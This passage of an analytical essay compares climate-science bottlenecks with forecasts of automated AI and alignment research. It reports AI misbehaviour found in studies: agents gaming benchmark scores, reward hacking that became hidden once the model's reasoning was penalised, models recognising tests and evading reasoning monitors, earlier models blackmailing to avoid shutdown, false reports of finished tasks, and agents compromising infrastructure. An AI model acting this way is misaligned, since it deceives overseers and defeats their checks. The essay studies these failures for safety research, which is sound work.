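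Whitfill and Wu then counted the number of large experiments as an input, instead of the raw amount of computing. This may be the more useful measure, because developers often need to test an idea in a model nearly as large as the ones they plan to release. The elasticity was now −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

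An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 380 times as much of it per employee. The elasticity is then 2.58 (10^2.58 is about 380). Suppose the company's training runs also grow 1,000-fold. An experiment of a given size relative to those runs then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only 0.38 times as many per employee. Because a hundredfold price increase has cut the number of experiments per employee by less than two thirds, the elasticity for experiments is only about 0.2.

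The data can't show which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. It also puts nearly the same variable on both sides of their second equation, so the equation's close fit to the data means little. The first estimate rests on somewhat better data, but if its definition were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

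### The case against a binding limit

Forethought argues that estimates from manufacturing overstate how much computing limits research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply cognitive labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers may become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if every employee were as good as the best one. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit whatever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might adapt in this way within weeks.

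Forethought also finds the implied limits hard to believe. A limit below ten times today's pace seems implausible to it because unlimited researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every layer of the software. This is an intuition, as Forethought more or less concedes when it says that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

A better argument is that AI research can reduce the computing its own experiments need. If new software needs half as much computing to reach a given level of ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. One objection is that only near-frontier experiments count. Forethought answers that progress did not slow over the past decade, even though training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips and so reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run.

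That answer is less decisive than it looks, because companies also hired far more researchers in those years, which may have hidden the effect. Some improvements also seem to help only in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. A team that experimented only on small models might miss much of the gain.

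Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that limited computing would probably not stop an acceleration early on. The table suggests a little more caution, since 1,000 times the labour gives only 10 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2, and 32 times if it is 0. The note gives a 10 to 40% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which better software multiplies effective training computing at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

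The argument about experiments that need less computing also applies to part of climate science. Emulators, for example, let researchers run many more simulations on the same machine. But if K is the number of years of satellite data, no algorithm can increase it.

### A company with less time to think

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask what would happen if an AI company had less cognitive labour. They imagine a normal company with 4,000 researchers and engineers, a year to work and a fixed amount of computing. A slow company has the same total computing but only a week to use it, and it has only 800 staff, none better than the normal company's median employee. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, guesses that the normal company would need a tenth of the year or less to match the slow company's entire output.

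An automated company differs from the normal one about as much as the slow company does, but in the other direction. It has 200,000 researchers, all among the best in the world, who think 50 times faster and so get 50 years of work done in a year. If going from normal to automated speeds up progress by as much as going from normal to slow reduces it, the automated company should progress at least ten times faster than the normal one. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects the slow company to do far worse than the normal one, but automation to achieve little, needs to explain why today's balance between people and computing happens to be the point where extra thinking stops helping.

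One explanation is that companies have already balanced staff and computing. A farm with enough water would grow much less wheat if it lost nearly all that water, but only a little more if it had a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that computing for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without any sign of such a narrow optimum. But that growth took more than a decade, and companies changed their methods along the way. The slow company would suffer partly because its methods were designed for a larger staff. If it had always been that small, it would have developed different methods, so the comparison probably overstates its handicap and therefore the benefit of automation.

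The thought experiment is also compatible with a fairly tight limit on computing. Fifty times as many researchers working 50 times faster supply 2,500 times the labour. With a ρ of −0.2, the production function gives a speed-up of about 12 times, without accounting for the researchers' quality. That lies between Greenblatt's minimum and best guess. A climate institute given the same upgrade could do 50 years of thinking in one year, but its satellite record would grow by only a year in that time.

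### Whether the gains would compound

A one-time speed-up of 10 or 20 would matter less than one that kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in human staff or computing. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

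Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so the team sets the return to research at 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and puts the last number at about 6.5. The middle number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research more than about 15% more productive.

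Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high and concludes that AI progress had not become self-sustaining. It also thinks the gain per point is probably rising.

The margin is thin. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. But if Claude had only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be 4% per point, below either threshold.

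In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) splits the condition into two requirements. AI systems must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will hold up everything else. They must also do more work per unit of computing, or the AI workers that a fixed stock of chips can run will be spread over ever more tasks. Progress accelerates by itself only if the returns on both exceed 1.

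The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for the growing share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency estimate means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required doubling. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

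The higher figure may be too generous. Tadepalli infers the share of research AI can do from its time horizon, the length of task AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Under this method, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work still left to people. The method therefore treats a week of programming and a week spent finding a question worth asking as equally hard. The model also leaves out computing for experiments, the limit that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

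### How much AI speeds up AI research now

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

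Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The trend does fit Anthropic's own statements. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is a doubling plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. The economic models leave open whether it will.

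It would help to know how much of each kind of work Claude does. Tadepalli describes a catalogue that divides Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by staff time and rates how far it is automated, but only aggregate shares are public. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest went no faster, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1.33 times. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work instantly, or also speed up the part that people lead.

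Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also said in an interview published on 29 November 2026 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The remark is only weak evidence that AI has sped up progress, because AI could contribute a great deal to each new model without pushing progress above its earlier trend.

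### Checkable tasks and matters of judgement

The gains so far are largest where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven.

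The models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a similar pattern in older data. It detected an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks with no automatic check may not have sped up as much.

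The way developers train models probably explains much of this gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. As Newsroom America explains, the method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

AI's research judgement is improving on at least one measure. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude did as well or better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. Choosing the next step is much of what researchers do. In AI research, though, an experiment often shows within hours or days whether the choice was good. People are also more likely than usual to have chosen badly at the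 difficult moments Anthropic selected.

These results suggest that AI could already do much of the coding and checking in a climate assessment, but less of the weighing of evidence. At the current rate of improvement, it may soon do more of the weighing too. Some obstacles would still remain, because better judgement doesn't remove them.

### Which climate obstacles automation would relieve

The table therefore assumes AI researchers as good as the best people in every relevant field, working with today's computers and instruments. The ratings are rough judgements. "Not at all" applies only to the obstacle itself, and researchers can sometimes work around it, as the 2020 team did by combining evidence.

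| Obstacle | Relief from automation | What would still hold researchers up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, coding and checking calculations | Fully | Nothing |
| Tracing the data and code that studies share | Fully, where both are public | Nothing |
| Exploring combinations of a model's adjustable numbers | Partly | Computing for the runs |
| Simulating low clouds directly | Partly | Computing, and time steps that must run in order |
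| Finding better cloud formulas | Partly | Observations to test them against |
| Errors that all the models share | Partly | Independent evidence that reveals them |
| Interpreting records of ancient climates | Partly | Places and periods that left no usable record |
| Choosing priors and weighing evidence | Partly | Choices that the data can't settle |
| Replacing ageing satellites | Partly | Manufacturing, launches and funding |
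| Missing measurements of preindustrial air | Not at all | Nobody took them |
| The short satellite record | Not at all | Calendar time |
| The slow warming of the deep ocean | Not at all | Decades to centuries of waiting |

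## Automated alignment research so far, and the problem of checking it

Most alignment experiments run on computers and finish within hours or days, so automated researchers could do many of them. It is harder to tell whether the results show that an AI system is safe. People can check some alignment work by looking at a score, but other work only by thinking and arguing about it.

### Scores, experiments and arguments

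The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improves | Lowering the rate at which a model deceives users in a test |
| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
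| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Judging whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe |

Carlsmith sorts research by which checks are available, not by how much insight it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also change category. Ideas about deceptive AI were once purely conceptual, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

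Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work in the first two rows. People have a good record of judging experiments, and alignment researchers can experiment on a model much more freely than neuroscientists can on a brain. People have a weaker record on conceptual questions, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Mistakes may also do more harm in alignment. Developers can try again if a flawed idea ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, but they might not get another chance if they accept a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe.

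### A weak teacher and a strong student

Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of AI agents a research problem with a score attached. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model has to learn the task from those labels. The score, called the performance gap recovered, is

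(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, but the gap is very large.

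The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team applied a third method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they set up this test badly. They also note that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

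The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so an agent could change one test answer, see whether the score rose, and learn the correct label. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Even without cheating, choosing a method by its test score makes that score somewhat too high. On the mathematics task, agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often right, so they used it instead of learning from the teacher. Such shortcuts even worked on the separate, harder problems the team had set aside to catch them, because the same pattern held there.

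### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour that already had benchmarks. Four concern honesty: deception, hallucination (claims that a given source does not support), concealed uncertainty, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two concern misuse and security: jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model is reading, which it then obeys). The other four are power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a score instead of doing the task).

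Four agents first surveyed the literature on a failure. Five more, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel. Each agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each agent then trained a small model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

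Each method's score on a benchmark was how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one it closed, as a percentage. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so they could not do well by neglecting one benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. The team also disqualified methods that clearly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

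The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour from another over several turns, and the trained models did better in nearly every case. Methods developed on only one benchmark did not generalise.

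### The comparison with 28 researchers

The 28 human competitors had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, after working for up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the best automated method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the human score. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

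Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could revise their ideas repeatedly after seeing results, which the researchers could not do. The automated score is also the best of about 150, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of 3 points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was.

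The size of the automated researchers' advantage depends heavily on whether averages or best results are compared. Anthropic reports in its summary that they closed 85% of the deception gap on average across runs, while the ideas of six human researchers averaged 20%. But it also reports that the best automated method was 20% better than the best human idea, which would mean one person's idea closed roughly two thirds of the gap without any revision. The study is strong evidence that agents can search quickly and cheaply for methods that raise a score, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than experienced people.

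A further experiment was closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the final result came from Petri, which also produced the score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. The released model's training also had to cover more than these ten failures, so the experiment does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the usual training.

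The team found cheating less often than in the earlier study. After the runs, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents had imitated the benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so the monitor could share the agents' blind spots and miss some of their cheating.

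The study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, in which case an automated researcher could no longer test an idea in half an hour. The team also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

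### How sound results can add up to false assurance

Before releasing a new model, a company needs an overall judgement of how likely the model is to be dangerous. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could make this judgement confidently wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. The agents estimate the probability that their successor is scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the successor joins the workforce.

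Making that estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. One is deciding how well a measurable result, such as a score on an honesty test, predicts how a model would behave when it could do serious harm. Nobody can safely test this directly. Another is combining many results whose errors may be related.

Human researchers face the same problems, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect them to be worse with AI. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain after training are the ones people don't notice. AI systems can also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being examined. Reviewers would also have far more work to read, and might eventually face arguments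 that no person can follow.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Developers can't rely on this process to correct an overconfident safety assessment, because they might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

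Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the problem of related errors with ten papers, each reporting evidence that a new model isn't scheming. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose each paper reports a test that a scheming model passes 45% of the time and any other model passes 90% of the time, so a pass is half as likely if the model is scheming. Before the tests, researchers put the chance of scheming at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the tests are independent, ten passes divide the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

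Now suppose that all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how AI models work, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every test as easily as any other model. Compared with a model that isn't scheming, the relative likelihood that a scheming one passes all ten is then

(0.9 × 1/1,024) + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.101

Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 0.101 gives 0.025, or a chance of about 2.5%. That is 100 times the first estimate, although all ten papers reported their results correctly. A thousand more papers with the same assumption would lower the chance only from 2.46% to 2.44%, just as more runs leave a climate model's bias unchanged. Research that reduced the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 2% would lower the 2.46% to 0.5%.

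Automated researchers may share more assumptions than people do, because copies of one model have the same training and similar habits. The August study gives some evidence of this. In it, 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of their methods for power seeking used one family of techniques. But the agents also read the same literature survey and each other's results, which would make human teams converge too. Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal shared assumptions, because a group of papers can be statistically dependent even when no two of them are correlated.

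Bowkis and colleagues make a convincing warning, but they don't estimate how large the correlations are or how often reviewers would miss them. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. People caught these cases, so the figures are evidence that AI systems make misleading claims, but not that those claims go undetected.

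### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, researchers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it also becomes good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing.

Another is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version, an AI system breaks a hard question into smaller ones that are easier for people to answer. In another, two AI systems debate and a person decides which is right. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions will still call for judgement on which experts disagree, and that existing methods have no good way of recombining the answers when their errors are related.

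Researchers can test such methods on questions whose answers they know. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise for a collection of research papers, with one team hiding errors and another looking for them. They also propose having agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that people could check those studies closely. A second agent would score the studies by how well it could predict the original conclusions from them. But the score would reward agreement with the original research, including any mistaken assumptions.

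Carlsmith thinks researchers could run many of these experiments by automating empirical work, which could help automate conceptual work later. For example, researchers who can check physics problems of moderate difficulty could train a model on easy problems and test it on moderate ones. Success would be some evidence that the model also does well on problems too hard for them to check. The approach fails if a scheming model behaves well only where it expects people to check.

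### Leike's more hopeful view

Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong study who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks people can avoid much of this difficulty. Leike (2026) writes in *Alignment is not solved* that today's researchers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need to build a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could still read and understand its work, because it would be at a human level and in their own field. If people can solve the larger problem, such a system should be able to as well, and much faster.

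Leike is encouraged by how much easier models became to align during 2025. Several earlier models would cheat on tests or blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added some training data aimed at such behaviour, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate of misbehaviour in its tests was close to zero. Many parts of alignment research also have scores that agents can work to improve. Leike suggests that models lacking the judgement to pick a promising idea could try many, keep the most interesting findings and replicate them several times.

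Leike also reports that Anthropic's alignment researchers made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. Replication would expose lucky results, but not an error that every copy of the model makes. Leike disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about whether people can judge human-level research well enough. He is confident because he thinks people can understand such research, while Bowkis and colleagues argue that even experts who understand every paper can misjudge what the papers show together. The August study supports Leike for failures that have benchmarks, but its agents did not have to make an overall safety assessment.

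Much of Leike's evidence that alignment has improved comes from automated audits, which Leike calls very imperfect but the best measure available. It therefore matters whether models can improve their audit scores without behaving better.

### When a better score doesn't mean better behaviour

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that made this check less reliable. The run was meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, but by accident the penalty also applied to its written reasoning.

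According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used words associated with reward hacking 61% less often over the course of training, but features of its solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that reward hacking was declining.

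In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It was a small run and not part of any released model, but the result agrees with a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited by Carlsmith, in which a model trained not to express bad intentions in its reasoning kept cheating without expressing them. Google gave the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The August study relied on the same signal. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating because Claude tends to reveal it in its reasoning.

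A model can also score better because it recognises tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, it will misbehave in 5.5% of them. If a later version recognises 90%, the rate falls to 1.9%, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages from OpenAI's system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). These findings make the model's good test results harder to interpret, though they don't establish that it behaves worse in real use.

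Test awareness need not account for much of a model's improvement. Leike says Anthropic found a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. After developers removed it, the model recognised fewer tests and also misbehaved less. If awareness had been hiding a lot of misbehaviour, the model should have misbehaved more. Leike's best guess is that awareness affects the scores, but much less than real progress does, though this applies only to Anthropic's models of the time.

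### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research offers a different kind of check because it examines a model's internal activity as well as its words and actions. If researchers could tell what a model was trying to do, they could trust some of its work even when they couldn't judge the work itself. Anthropic has used internal measurements to estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affected the test results.

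Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could yield benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were progressing better, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on them. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

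Even an unreliable tool can help a lot if its errors are independent of those in other tests. In the example of the ten papers, suppose researchers add one internal test that does not depend on the shared assumption, and that a scheming model is a fifth as likely to pass it as a model that is not scheming. A pass would lower the chance of scheming from 2.5% to 0.5%. No number of further papers that rely on the shared assumption could do this. The benefit could disappear if developers trained models to pass the test, since a model might then learn to pass without changing its aims.

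## What the climate case implies for forecasts of automated alignment research

AI companies have planned for years to hand much of alignment research over to AI. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (quoted in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*). OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then and set a four-year deadline for solving the core problems. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

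### Current timetables

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 to work on both alignment and more capable models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached an interim goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The planned researcher could also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures, and says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

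Some outside forecasters expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. As recently as August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their forecasts only slightly. They changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before.

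These dates concern AI research in general. Some people also expect most alignment work to happen in a short period just before AI becomes far more capable than people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI risk, Ajeya Cotra described a window of perhaps 6, 12 or 18 months in which society could redirect AI labour from building better AI to protecting against it. The plan works only if the window lasts at least about six months, people notice it approaching, and the AI systems of the time are good at safety research. Cotra warns that those systems might be good only at making better AI.

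*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* questions whether work done now is marginal if most of the work will happen in that window. Suppose people complete 10 units of research before the window opens. If AI then adds 1,000 units, people will have done about 1% of the total, and doubling their work would hardly change it. But if AI multiplies by 100 whatever people have prepared, such as well-posed questions and trustworthy tests, doubling the preparation doubles the result. Climate computing worked more like multiplication, since supercomputers multiplied the output of the formulas people gave them, including the errors.

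### Institutions as the bottleneck

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), challenges the idea of a critical 6 to 12 months. According to the paper, that idea depends on a "big" claim about automated alignment, namely that AI capability is the main limit on alignment research, so research productivity will rise along with the risks. The paper argues instead that progress depends on building institutional capacity and that structural barriers are the main bottleneck.

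Climate research has faced barriers of this kind. The IPCC could review only published research, and the 2020 assessment took 25 authors four years, much of it spent in discussion. OpenAI has faced them too, and its Superalignment team did not end for lack of intelligence. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and would have needed to do so even with cleverer agents.

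On the other hand, AI can remove some organisational obstacles. OpenAI reports that its agents are good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions for researchers. Companies can also reorganise quickly when their leaders want to. Institutions slow alignment research, but nobody has measured by how much, so it is hard to say whether they are the main bottleneck.

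### Which research speeds up first

The order in which AI speeds up different fields could matter as much as when the speedups happen. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares two scenarios. In one, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but alignment research only in 2032. In the other, safety research speeds up in 2030 while a shortage of computing holds capabilities research back, and by 2032 researchers have solved the key safety problems.

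To predict the order, the essay rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors. Each rating runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the most favourable to automation, and combines the author's judgement with those of three AI models. Averaging the published ratings for each group gives these figures:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, quick feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
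| Need for labour more than computing | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The essay's conclusion that most capabilities research will speed up first depends heavily on the feedback factor. Without it, the averages would be nearly equal, at 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. Safety rates higher on labour because many safety projects need relatively little computing, so extra thinking should help them more.

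The author spent about a week on the forecast and is quite unsure of the weights. Still, the forecast suggests that turning more safety problems into ones with measurable results could change the order. The essay also suggests that a company could spend a month using each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities.

### The argument from climate

The comparison with climate science supports an argument against the most optimistic forecasts:

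1. Climate scientists had ever more computing, but it did not narrow the range of climate sensitivity because other inputs stayed scarce.
2. The hardest alignment questions also need scarce inputs, namely evidence about systems that nobody has built yet and independent checks on the research.
3. Research automation does not supply these inputs as fast as it supplies cognitive labour.
4. Forecasts that convert AI labour into alignment progress at a fixed rate are therefore too optimistic.

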